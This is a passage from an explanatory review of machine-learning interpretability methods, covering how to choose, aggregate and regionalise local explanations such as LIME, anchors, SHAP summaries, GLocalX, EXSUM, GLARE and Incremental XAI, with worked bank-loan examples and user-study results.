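The change is large for such a small group. But no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and 12 people had thought of the background without help. Every prediction depended on the snow, so almost any selection of photographs would have revealed it. The experiment didn't test SP-LIME's choices, because the researchers hadn't worked out how to apply it to images. Unlike a word, which is the same feature in every document, a patch of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

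### Faults that nobody suspects

Snow behind a wolf is easy to see and to recognise as a bad reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when users don't know what to look for. They built faults into image classifiers by altering the training data. For one fault, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so a model meant to estimate bone age could learn to rely on the tag. The other two faults used a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images switched its output to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

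Someone who looks only at X-rays without the tag will never see the fault directly, because a saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Even X-rays with the tag gave ambiguous evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Maps from the faulty bone-age model scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, but maps from a sound model that didn't use the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A reader who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't be sure that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

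The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of two randomly assigned groups knew about the possible faults. Some participants saw saliency maps. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a named concept such as stripes affects the output, or the training images that most influenced the output. The table gives the median answers.

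| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only concept scores led participants to reject a faulty model, and only when the participants had been warned. The median ratings are slightly more encouraging, since unwarned participants with saliency maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one. But their rating of the faulty model was still in the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer may release the model anyway.

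These results don't contradict the husky test. The husky participants saw two revealing mistakes among ten predictions, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. Adebayo and colleagues also didn't test LIME. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their pessimism, arguing that some methods may be effective, and proposes a way to score any explanation method on faults unknown to the user. A high score would mean that the explanation contains evidence of the fault, but a person would still have to recognise it.

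Choosing examples is much easier once someone suspects that a model relies on a particular signal. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to look at inputs that contain that signal and to explain the output the signal is thought to favour. An engineer who wonders whether a model relies on hospital tags can pull out the X-rays that have them, without a general method for picking a representative set.

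### Rules that state where they apply

Readers can't tell from good examples alone how far to generalise. LIME might show that "not" makes one review more positive, without showing that this depends on the word "bad" coming after it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addressed this with the if-then rules described earlier. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". The model almost always classifies reviews containing both words as positive, and the rule gives no prediction for other reviews.

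An anchor's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same model output as the input being explained. Precision and reach, which the paper calls coverage, both depend on how the inputs are generated. For text, the method keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with similar words of the same grammatical type. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it tests the candidate rules on as many altered inputs as it needs to tell them apart, then keeps the ten most precise. It returns the rule with the greatest reach among those confidently estimated to have a precision of at least 95%.

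Features outside an anchor's rule can still be relevant, although the term "anchor" can suggest otherwise. In *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of anchors for text, a word can drop out of the rule because it occurs many times in the document. Random changes are then unlikely to remove every copy, so the output may stay the same even if the rule doesn't mention the word.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. One model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether a released prisoner would be rearrested. Each student used LIME for one model and anchors for the other. The students looked at ten predictions, then at one explanation, then at a second. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new people, and could say "I don't know" if they weren't very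 confident.

| Students saw | Income: answered | Income: correct when answered | Rearrest: answered | Rearrest: correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 55% | 64% | 83% |
| One LIME explanation | 89% | 68% | 55% | 98% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 25% | 98% |
| Two LIME explanations | 79% | 90% | 63% | 73% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 45% | 96% |

With anchors, students made fewer predictions but were usually right. They took 10 to 19 seconds per prediction, compared with 24 to 38 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. A similar test with a system that answers questions about pictures gave the same pattern, with 93% and 99% of predictions correct for the two pictures after one anchor.

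Anchors didn't help students predict the model correctly in more cases, though. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough share of all cases that they predicted correctly. After two explanations, this was about 54% with anchors and 71% with LIME for income, and 43% with anchors and 46% with LIME for rearrest. The main benefit of anchors was that students could tell when they couldn't predict the model, at least for rearrest, where they were wrong in about 2% of all cases, compared with 17% for LIME. Hase and Bansal required an answer for every input, which may explain why they found no clear benefit from anchors.

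Each anchor specifies which inputs it applies to, so we can measure how much of the model a set of anchors describes. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted the picking method to choose the rules that together apply to as many inputs as possible. For one model that predicts rearrest, ten picked anchors covered about half of the test cases. A random anchor covered 4.8% on average, so ten would cover an average of 48% if none overlapped, and less in practice because they do overlap. These figures assume that the reader remembers and applies all ten rules perfectly.

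To choose examples from a large set, the computer first has to find an anchor for every candidate input, which took a few seconds to a few minutes each in 2018. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs. That makes choosing from a large set faster, but doesn't increase the number of rules a person can take in.

The ten rules leave out half of the cases, and these are harder to describe. Near a decision boundary, or for a rare output, an anchor may need so many conditions that it applies to almost nobody. For one man in the income data, the model predicted a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. His anchor had nine conditions, including his age range, education, race and type of job. A method that favors rules covering many cases would pick such a rule last.

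### Choosing examples for a particular learner

Both picking methods score examples only by what they contain. A teacher would also consider what the reader already believes, and would show a countryside applicant to someone who assumes that self-employment raises scores everywhere.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, turned this idea into a selection method. It uses a computer model of the learner to work out what someone would infer from each possible set of examples. To teach that a classifier gives the label y to a photograph d, it chooses a set of examples τ with a probability proportional to

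f_L(y | d, τ)

which is the probability that the simulated learner expects the label y after seeing the examples. Sets that lead the learner to the right answer are therefore the most likely choices.

In the experiment, participants saw a photograph and predicted which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a neural network had given it. Some also saw two example photographs from each category, along with saliency maps. The simulated learner was the same neural network, modified to learn the categories from a few examples. The 66 participants who saw examples chosen by this method, together with maps, predicted the network's label correctly 55.0% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the 76 who saw neither.

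The scores are low because the researchers chose twice as many mistakes as correct classifications, and people tended to assume that the network would give the same answer they would. Anyone who always predicted a mistake would have scored about 67%. The explanations made participants more suspicious, so they correctly predicted 44% of the network's mistakes, compared with 33% without them, but only 79% of its correct answers, compared with 85%.

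The maps, rather than the examples, helped people detect mistakes. Adding examples made no significant difference overall across all the versions of the experiment. Chosen examples beat random ones when the network was right, especially for unfamiliar categories such as similar breeds of terrier, but not when it was wrong, which is a problem for anyone looking for faults. The simulated learner predicted what people would conclude only when their own knowledge already pointed to the answer.

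Yang and colleagues also chose new examples for every photograph, using the network's output for it, so each set of examples is a local explanation. The same approach could select a small, fixed set to teach someone about the whole model, by checking the simulated learner's predictions on many new inputs, but the experiment didn't test this. It would require a good model of how people generalise from several cases, which Chen and colleagues left open.

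### Common faults and rare ones

A few examples can be enough to reject a model. If a fault affects a share p of the explanations, n random ones will include it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Six examples are usually enough to show a fault as common as "Posting", at 22%. If a fault affects one applicant in 1,000, six examples would include it 0.6% of the time, and a reader would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Reading those at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours. The reader would also have to recognise the fault on seeing it, which Adebayo's unwarned participants mostly didn't.

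Picking examples makes a fault more likely to be shown only if the fault involves a feature that the method ranks as important and hasn't yet covered. The method will tend to miss faults involving a rare feature, because the feature's importance is low. It will also tend to miss faults where a common feature behaves differently for a small group, because that feature already counts as covered. If the dataset contains no example of the fault, no method of choosing from it can reveal the fault.

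A few examples are much weaker grounds for approving a model. If six random explanations all look reasonable, a reader can rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that would show up in more than 39% of explanations. This calculation doesn't apply to six picked explanations, because they aren't a random sample. They may show a wider range of features, but they don't show how often the model does something else.

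## Combining local explanations into one summary

An *aggregated explanation* is a global summary that a computer calculates from many local explanations. Every case can contribute to it, whereas someone who reads six selected explanations out of 10,000 never sees the rest. The computer can average the explanations, merge them into more general rules, or sort them into groups and describe each group. Each method reduces reading by leaving out information, so the summary can mislead a reader who needed that information.

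### Averages

In the bank's model, the effects of self-employment in the city and the countryside average out to

(20 + (−20)) / 2 = 0

so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that self-employment doesn't matter. If the computer ignores the signs, the average becomes

(|20| + |−20|) / 2 = 20

which shows that self-employment matters a great deal, but not whether it helps or hurts. Neither number mentions place.

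SHAP values have the same problem. When features are independent, each feature's SHAP values average zero over the whole population because the increases and decreases cancel out. Software therefore usually averages their sizes, ignoring their signs. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes how the SHAP package ranks features this way. For the bank's model, the average size is 4.0 points for place (12 points for the self-employed fifth of applicants and 2 for the rest) and 3.2 for employment status. Place ranks first, even though four-fifths of the applicants are employees, whose scores don't depend on where they live.

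A feature's average effect can also be small even though it strongly affects a few people. Suppose another bank subtracts 100 points from the one applicant in 1,000 who has a fraud warning on file, and adds 2 points for the half of applicants who have a landline. The table compares the average size of the SHAP values with two other measures that Okeson and colleagues tried. The range is the gap between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values, and the typical range is the gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles.

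| Feature | SHAP values | Average size | Range | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud warning | −99.9 with a warning, +0.1 without | 0.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Landline | +1 with a landline, −1 without | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The landline looks five times as important as the fraud warning when importance is measured by average size. The warning is far ahead when importance is measured by range, but a single odd case can inflate the range. The typical range excludes odd cases, but here it also misses the warning entirely.

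Okeson and colleagues found similar reversals in a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital losses ranked eighth by average size but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gains ranked third by average size but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much smaller average size but were in the top three for 34% of people.

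### Plots that keep the spread

The SHAP package can also show the individual values. Its beeswarm plot has a row for each feature, with a dot for each person's SHAP value. A dependence plot shows how one feature's SHAP value varies with the feature's value, again with one dot per person.

For the first bank's model, a dependence plot of employment status would put the self-employed in two clusters, at +8 and −8. A reader could see that something else changes the effect, and colouring the dots by place would show what. But a model with hundreds of features would need hundreds of these plots, and comparing them is so much work that developers go back to the averages.

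In 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who had used such tools. All ten had relied on rankings by average size at some point in their work, although some knew that these rankings understate rare but strong effects. Seven returned for a second interview of about an hour. They explored a model using the usual ranking, then saw the same features ranked four ways: by average size, range, typical range and how often each feature was in a person's top three.

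Five of the seven looked for features whose position changed from one ranking to another, either to learn about the model or to start debugging it. One developer, working with health data, noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible reading that probably came from missing or mistyped values. Three participants trusted the features that came high in several rankings.

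The extra rankings made participants less sure that they understood the model. Most of what these rankings revealed was already visible in the beeswarm and dependence plots that participants had during the first part of the interview, but the plots hadn't made them less confident. People may not use the detail in a display even when the display preserves all of it.

It is unclear whether the new doubts were justified, because none of the participants took a simulation test. They also all saw the usual ranking first, so some of the doubts may have come from spending longer with the model. Several participants worried that comparing four rankings would take too much time at work.

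### Merging rules

An average of feature importance scores from local explanations can't predict the model's output for a new input. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *GLocalX*, where they describe summaries of feature importance as just a set of numbers. Their method merges local rules into a shorter set that can make predictions.

*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) proposes explaining individual cases first and generalising afterwards. The proposal assumes that similar inputs tend to have similar explanations, which a computer can combine. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that a model without this property is probably overfitting, or learning quirks of its training data, and will do badly on new cases. This is plausible for many practical models, but the odd-number model can be right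 about every new input even though its sufficient rules have nothing in common to combine.

GLocalX works as follows:

1. Start with one rule for each explained case. Setzu and colleagues took theirs from LORE, a method that fits a decision tree to artificial inputs similar to the one being explained.
2. Measure how similar two rules are by counting the people to whom both apply and dividing by the number to whom at least one applies.
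3. Take the most similar pair and a sample of 128 people. If both rules apply to the same person and predict the same outcome, join them. If they predict different outcomes, cut back the less faithful rule.
4. Keep the result if it does at least as well as the original pair on a score that rewards both fidelity and short rules. If it doesn't, try the next most similar pair.
5. Repeat, treating each merged set of rules as a unit, until only one set remains or no merge helps. Then discard the least faithful rules.

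Merging two rules drops any feature that appears in only one of them and widens the ranges of the others. Suppose one rule approves self-employed city applicants with debts below 5,000, and another approves city applicants over 40 with debts below 8,000. The merged rule approves every city applicant with debts below 8,000, including a 25-year-old employee who owes 7,000, even though neither original rule covered her. Merging shortens the summary but relies on guesses about applicants like her, and step 4 uses a score to reject any merge whose loss of fidelity outweighs its gain in simplicity.

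Setzu and colleagues considered the safer approach of removing only rules that lie entirely inside others, but rejected it because the remaining rules would be just as local as before.

Cutting a rule can leave some people without one. In a simplified version of an example by Setzu and colleagues, the more faithful rule refuses loans of at least 10,000 to people aged 25 or over, while the other grants loans above 8,000 to people aged 20 or over. The cut keeps the refusal rule unchanged and restricts the granting rule to people aged 20 to 25 who want between 8,000 and 10,000. A 22-year-old who wants 12,000 now has no rule, although only the granting rule applied to her before. GLocalX gives anyone without a rule the most common outcome.

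Setzu and colleagues applied the method to a random forest that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It reduced 1,515 local rules to six, which matched the forest's output 86% of the time. For comparison, they trained an ordinary decision tree on census data and got 5,452 rules averaging almost 17 conditions each, which is more than anyone could take in.

Six rules are short enough to read, but a reader can't always tell from them what the forest will predict. One rule predicts that men under 45 with at least four earlier offences won't reoffend, and another predicts that anyone with a value below 8 for past time in prison will. A 30-year-old man with five earlier offences and a value of 2 for time in prison falls under both. GLocalX resolves such conflicts by using the more accurate rule, but the published list doesn't give the accuracies. Three of the six rules only add conditions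 to another rule with the same outcome, so they matter only when rules conflict in this way.

The 86% is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the remaining 14% are spread evenly or concentrated in one group, such as older women. Setzu and colleagues judged their summaries by fidelity, accuracy, number of rules and rule length, none of which measures how well a person can use the rules.

### Naming the parts of a picture

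A computer can merge rules about age and debt because these features mean the same thing for every applicant. Image patches don't have a shared meaning from one image to the next, which was also the obstacle to using SP-LIME on photographs. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) addresses this by naming the patches.

For two of their datasets, people labelled parts such as "head", "wing" and "beak" in 15% of the photographs. For each unlabelled photograph, the computer finds a similar labelled one and copies the names to the matching regions. It then explains the classifier's output by searching for the smallest sets of regions that keep the score for the correct class above 90% of the original when everything else is blurred. Because the regions have names, an explanation of one bee-eater photograph, such as "head, wing and beak", can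 also apply to many other photographs.

The computer builds the summary by greedily picking a few explanations that together apply to as many photographs as possible. The reader gets a short list of rules and the share of new photographs that each one applies to. The shares show which rules describe the classifier's usual behaviour and which describe exceptions.

The copied names can also be wrong. In a test on 158 categories, they were right for 84% of regions on average. If mistakes were independent, all three names in a rule based on three regions would be right only about 60% of the time.

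The choice of vocabulary also affects how general a rule looks. In an illustration by Rathore and Tadepalli, the rule "head and body" covers 19% of the photographs, but "head above body" covers 54%, because it also covers photographs whose explanations include a tail. Neither rule can replace the classifier. Rathore and Tadepalli warn that the same rule may hold for several classes, and many birds have a head above a body.

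### Grouping similar explanations

*Clustering* sorts explanations into groups. This can avoid some of the problems with averaging, because effects in opposite directions can end up in different groups instead of cancelling out. A common version chooses the groups so that the explanations in each are as close as possible to the group's average.

The table shows what this does to the SHAP values from the first bank's model, where one applicant in five is self-employed.

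| Number of groups | Members | Average for employment status | Average for place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Two | Self-employed, city | +8 | +12 |
| | Everyone else | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| Three | Self-employed, city | +8 | +12 |
| | Self-employed, countryside | −8 | −12 |
| | Employees | 0 | 0 |

Three groups give an accurate picture of the model. With two, the self-employed applicants from the countryside are grouped with the employees, and a reader would not learn that the countryside applicants score 20 points below average. Singling out the countryside applicants instead would fit equally well but hide the city ones. Someone who doesn't already know the model has to try different numbers of groups and judge which result makes sense.

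Grouping could also reveal a fault that nobody suspected. If a tenth of a classifier's saliency maps highlight the same corner of the picture, they may form their own group, and a person who looks at a few of them may notice a hospital tag there. Even a distinct group would need checking, though, because Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from sound models can look similar.

Explanations of *graph neural networks* are harder to group. These networks classify items using both the items' own features and their links to other items. For example, one might predict a scientific paper's topic from its words and the papers it cites. A local explanation of that prediction is a small piece of the citation network, and exactly the same piece rarely occurs twice.

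Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, tested GLGExplainer, which groups such pieces and combines the groups into a logical formula. On six of eight datasets, it produced no formula or ran out of memory. On the other two, its formulas agreed with the network 22% and 30% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because GLGExplainer was designed for classifying whole small graphs, such as molecules, rather than single items in a large graph.

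Armgaan and colleagues' own method, GnnXemplar, groups the items themselves instead of their explanations. It draws on exemplar theory, the psychological theory that people classify a new thing by comparing it with typical examples they remember. The method looks for typical items in the network's internal representation, where items that the network treats as similar lie close together. Each item represents the items that share its predicted class and have it among their nearest neighbours. The method chooses exemplars greedily so that together they represent as many items as possible, with the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME.

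A language model then writes a rule for each exemplar's group. It receives descriptions of items inside and outside the group and writes a short program to tell them apart. After each run of the program, the language model receives the errors and writes a new version. After several rounds, it translates the program into English. An item belongs to a class if it satisfies the rule of at least one of the class's exemplars.

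The rules agreed with the networks on 78% to 93% of test items, depending on the dataset. One rule exposed a fault in the network that classified users of a question-and-answer website. Inactive users there are mostly linked to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described people linked to other inactive users. When Armgaan and colleagues looked at some examples, they found that the network was wrongly labelling the neighbours as inactive too. The rule had described the network's behaviour correctly, and it helped explain why so many of the users labelled inactive were in fact active.

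### Evidence from readers

There is little direct evidence on whether summaries help people. In *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018) combined local explanations and let people compare subsets of the data, such as correct and incorrect predictions. They report that this significantly affected people's ability to detect biases in data, but they call the paper work in progress.

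Comparing subsets can fix the averages in the bank's example, but only if the user thinks to divide applicants by place. Dividing them by age or income would still give an average of zero in every subset, as long as neither is related to where people live.

Armgaan and colleagues asked 60 people to choose between two presentations of the same explanation, one in words and one as a diagram of linked items. Each person made five comparisons, and people chose the words in 200 of the 300. The margin was smallest (36 to 24) for a diagram that the researchers had kept small and simple. This supports their view that large diagrams overwhelm people, but people's preferences don't show which presentation they understood better.

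### Checking a general claim against many explanations

People also summarize explanations in their heads. After seeing a few, they might conclude that a film-review classifier relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for". *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) introduced a way to test such conclusions on all the available explanations.

The user first turns the conclusion into a rule that states which words it applies to and what range their SHAP values should fall in. The software then calculates three things:

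- reach: the share of all words to which the rule applies;
- validity: the share of those words whose SHAP values fall in the stated range;
- sharpness: 1 minus the probability that the SHAP value of a randomly chosen word would fall in that range.

Sharpness is necessary because a vague rule is almost always valid. For example, someone can predict that every SHAP value will lie between −1 and 1 and never be wrong, without having learned anything about the model.

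In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48. Zhou and colleagues found that words at least as positive as "memorable" make up 1.6% of the text and nearly always contribute less than 0.48. A reader generalizing from that review would naturally conclude that they contribute at least that much.

| Claimed SHAP value of words at least as positive as "memorable" | Validity | Sharpness |
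|---|---|---|
| 0.48 or more | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 or more | 90.4% | 28.6% |

A reader who wants to be right nine times out of ten can make only the weaker claim that very positive words rarely make a review look more negative. The conclusion about words like "for" is more reliable but still not reliable enough, since only 64% of these common words had SHAP values between −0.05 and 0.05.

Zhou and colleagues then simulated readers who infer rules from 1, 10 or 30 explanations, chosen at random or by SP-LIME. Some started from a belief, such as that positive words should have above-average SHAP values, and their rules had low validity because the belief was often wrong. Others based their rules on the range of values they had seen. After ten explanations, only one of these rules had a validity above 80%. It concerned common words and came from random examples. SP-LIME's more varied examples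 generally produced less valid rules because they under-represented common words.

A third kind of simulated reader made a separate rule for every word. After 30 explanations, this reader had more than 500 rules, but they covered less than 60% of the text. Similar words had very different ranges, so the rules didn't give a general picture.

The researchers also used the software to write a summary themselves, based on explanations of 300 sentences. Its nine rules covered every word. On 1,910 other sentences, its validity was 89.4%, but its sharpness was only 26.2%. A randomly chosen SHAP value would therefore have satisfied the rules about 74% of the time, so much of the summary's success came from wide ranges. MIT's *Unpacking black-box models* illustrates the method with negation words such as "not" and "nothing", and the rule for these was among the more informative, with a sharpness of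 65%. The rule for weakly positive words was nearly uninformative, with a sharpness of 11%.

Writing the rules revealed, surprisingly, that common words like "the" and "of" sometimes had more influence than strongly emotional ones and tended to push reviews towards a positive rating. Zhou and colleagues think this is because SHAP tests a word by hiding it. Hiding "the" or "of" makes a sentence ungrammatical, and the classifier seems to rate ungrammatical sentences more negatively. If so, the rule describes how the classifier rates sentences with missing words, which may matter little for the reviews it normally receives.

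A second summary, for a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, had 11 rules, with a validity of 90% and a sharpness of 29%. A computer-generated summary with one rule per word was equally sharp, but it had over 2,000 rules, covered less of the text and had a validity of 84%. The people who wrote the 11 rules had noticed that a word appearing in both questions tends to have similar importance in each, a pattern that rules about individual words cannot express.

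Experts in explanation methods wrote the summaries, spending about three hours on each, and nobody tested whether other people could learn from the rules. The rules predict SHAP or LIME values, so a reader could know them perfectly and still be unable to predict the classifier's rating of the next review. Even so, the results suggest why people who study a handful of local explanations do badly on simulation tests. The explanations vary so much that simple conclusions drawn from them are usually wrong.

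### Summaries too long to read

A faithful summary of a complex model can be too long for a person to take in. Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) point out in *GLARE* that an accurate global explanation of an image classifier may contain thousands of rules. They suggest that people query such a summary instead of reading it.

GLARE stores the explanations in a database. A user types a question such as "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?", and a language model translates it into a database query. The researchers trained the language model on 50,000 artificial questions based on 24 types of query, including percentages, rankings and comparisons between classes. The system runs the query, states the result in a sentence and shows some of the photographs it is based on.

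In one example, a user asks which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms. The answer begins with walls (80%) and sofas (60%). Those percentages come from only 15 photographs, a number the user can work out from the counts in the database but not from the answer alone.

The main version used Gemma 2, a fairly small language model from 2024. The table shows how often its queries returned the right result.

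| Test questions | Right result |
|---|---|
| New questions of the 24 familiar types | 95.2% |
| The same types, for a different set of photographs and objects | 89.6% |
| Questions with spelling mistakes | 79.6% |
| Familiar types in unfamiliar wording | 45.1% |
| Questions that need a new type of query | 19.5% |

A program that only looked for fixed phrases scored 74.4% on the first set, so the language model was an improvement. But the model got only 12% of 34 informal questions right, and it failed all seven questions with a double negative. A stronger language model would probably do better on these.

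GLARE's wrong answers are hard to spot. On the 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or new types of query, 99.3% of the queries ran without an error, but only 35% returned the right result. When a question needs an unfamiliar type of query, GLARE tends to run the closest familiar one. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation because the system doesn't crash. This may be worse for the user than a crash, because she gets a fluent answer to a different question from the one she asked.

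The tests measured whether GLARE found the right entries in its database. No people took part, so the tests can't show whether asking questions helps someone understand the classifier better than reading a shorter summary would.

A user also has to know what to ask. If she suspects that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, she can check this in seconds. Without a suspicion, she can ask which objects matter most often for a class, but the answer will put common patterns first, just as an average does. She can also ask for the rarest objects, but she won't be able to tell from the list which of them point to a fault. Her questions can only cover things that the database has names for. GLARE's developers trained it on a database with names for 150 kinds of object, so if a classifier relied on a blurred background, no question about objects would reveal it.

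## Explaining a model by regions or as a whole

A computer can describe a model without starting from local explanations by fitting a simple surrogate directly to the model's outputs, either over all inputs or separately over a few regions. With fewer regions, the reader has less to remember, but each surrogate has to fit a wider variety of cases.

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) compare how much people must remember by counting *factors*, their word for the weights in a linear explanation. The table shows the number of factors for n features, k regions and N inputs.

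| Explanation | Factors | With 4 features, 2 regions and 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One surrogate for all inputs | n | 4 |
| One surrogate per region | kn | 8 |
| One local explanation per input | Nn | 40,000 |

The last row gives a maximum, because local explanations of a linear model would repeat the same four factors. The count also leaves out the boundaries between regions. A tree that divides the inputs into k regions has k − 1 conditions, and a reader has to remember those too.

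### One surrogate for everything

A single surrogate can fit the first bank's model very badly. If one applicant in five is self-employed, the best linear surrogate gives self-employment a weight of 0, because its effects in the city and the countryside cancel out. It gives living in the city a weight of 8, since city applicants score 8 points higher on average.

| Applicant | Model's score compared with the average | Single surrogate | Separate surrogates for city and countryside |
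|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, city | +20 | +4 | +20 |
| Self-employed, countryside | −20 | −4 | −20 |
| Employee, city | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Employee, countryside | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The single surrogate is wrong about every applicant. An explanation with two regions is exact and uses only one factor in each, self-employment, which adds 20 points in the city and subtracts 20 in the countryside.

A surrogate this poor can still have high fidelity if the bank announces only its decisions, not its scores. Suppose the bank rejects anyone who scores more than 10 points below the average. Only self-employed applicants from the countryside score that low, and they make up a tenth of applicants. The single surrogate never predicts a score more than 4 points below the average, so it approves everyone. It agrees with 90% of the bank's decisions, but a reader relying on it would think the bank rejects nobody.

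Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, warn that a high-fidelity explanation may not reflect a model's biases and can mislead people into trusting a problematic model. But Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, consider simplified models useful for teaching trained professionals to predict a complex system's decisions and anticipate how it might break. A professional would also have to know where the simplified model fails, which an overall fidelity score doesn't show.

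### Finding the regions

A *linear model tree* finds regions by trial and error. For each feature and each possible cut-off, it divides the data in two, fits a linear surrogate to each part and adds up their errors. It keeps the split with the lowest total error and can then split each part again.

For the bank's model, two splits reduce the error to zero. One divides applicants by place, as in the table. The other divides them by employment status and shows that place makes no difference for employees but a 40-point difference for the self-employed. The first is probably more useful to someone thinking of leaving a job, and the second to a self-employed person thinking of moving.

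The tree-building method chooses each split only by how much it immediately reduces the error, which is a problem for the odd-number model. Whichever feature the first split fixes, the output still depends on whether an odd or even number of the others are on, so no first split reduces the error. A linear surrogate is exact only in regions where all but one of the features are fixed, so explaining a model with 10 features exactly takes 512 regions.

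MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), developed by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), lets readers choose which features define the regions. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, their paper on the method, gives the example of a doctor studying a model that diagnoses depression. She might want to know how the model's predictions differ for patients with different exercise and smoking habits. MUSE produces outer rules that describe groups of patients and inner rules that describe what the model predicts within each group.

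MUSE picks the rules from a long list of candidates. It gives a set of rules a higher score if the rules:

- disagree with the model on fewer inputs;
- cover more inputs;
- overlap less with one another;
- contain fewer conditions;
- use different features to define the groups and to predict the output.

The user decides how much each of these counts and limits the number of rules, conditions per rule and groups. Finding the best set of rules would take too long, so MUSE uses a search that is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that people could use its explanations to reason accurately and quickly about complex models.

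Other methods look for regions where features interact as little as possible. They start by drawing a curve for each input that shows how the model's output would change if one feature varied. The average of these curves can be misleading, as *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) illustrates with the equation

Y = 0.2·X₁ − 5·X₂ + 10·X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Raising X₂ by one unit lowers Y by 5 when X₃ is negative and raises it by 5 when X₃ is positive. Both cases are equally common, so the average curve for X₂ is flat, just as the average effect of self-employment is zero.

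*REPID* (2022) groups curves with similar shapes, which in this example means splitting the inputs at X₃ = 0. It chooses regions for one feature at a time, a drawback described in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023). Someone interested in five features may have to learn five different ways of dividing up the inputs. The software package in *Effector* (2024) draws one curve per region and calculates how much variation each average curve hides, so a user can see when an average is unreliable.

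Regions can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods, which is the aim of *GRANITE* (2026). Methods can disagree about how to share the credit for an interaction. For the self-employed city applicant, SHAP gave 8 points to employment status and 12 to place. If the comparison includes only city applicants, place is the same for everyone, so it can't receive credit.

*Regional Explanations* (2026) clusters inputs for which similar features are important, then turns the clusters into regions. The second step is necessary because inputs with similar explanations aren't always close together. Without a stated boundary, a reader wouldn't know which explanation applies to a new case.

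*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, by Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, arranges explanations in a tree, from a global explanation at the root to local ones at the leaves, so a reader can choose how much detail to look at. However, Bo and colleagues point out that the method doesn't keep explanations at different levels similar, so learning one may not help someone learn the next.

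### Ordinary cases first, then exceptions

Bo and colleagues designed Incremental XAI to make regional explanations easier to learn. It explains ordinary cases first and then describes how unusual ones differ. The researchers compare this to physics lessons, where students learn Newton's mechanics before relativity.

In their main example, a random forest predicts house prices in King County, in the US state of Washington, from data on 21,613 sales. The explanations use four features: number of bathrooms, living area, building grade and age. A linear model tree split the houses at a living area of 2,500 square feet, and the smaller houses were the majority. The two parts of the explanation are

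ordinary houses: estimate = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₄x₄

unusual houses: estimate = (w₀ + Δ₀) + (w₁ + Δ₁)x₁ + … + (w₄ + Δ₄)x₄

where each x is a feature, each w is a base factor and each Δ is a change for larger houses. For example, 1,000 square feet adds $95,000 to the price of a smaller house. The change for larger houses is another $120,000, making $215,000.

Training minimises

Σ (estimate − forest's prediction)² + λ Σ |Δ|

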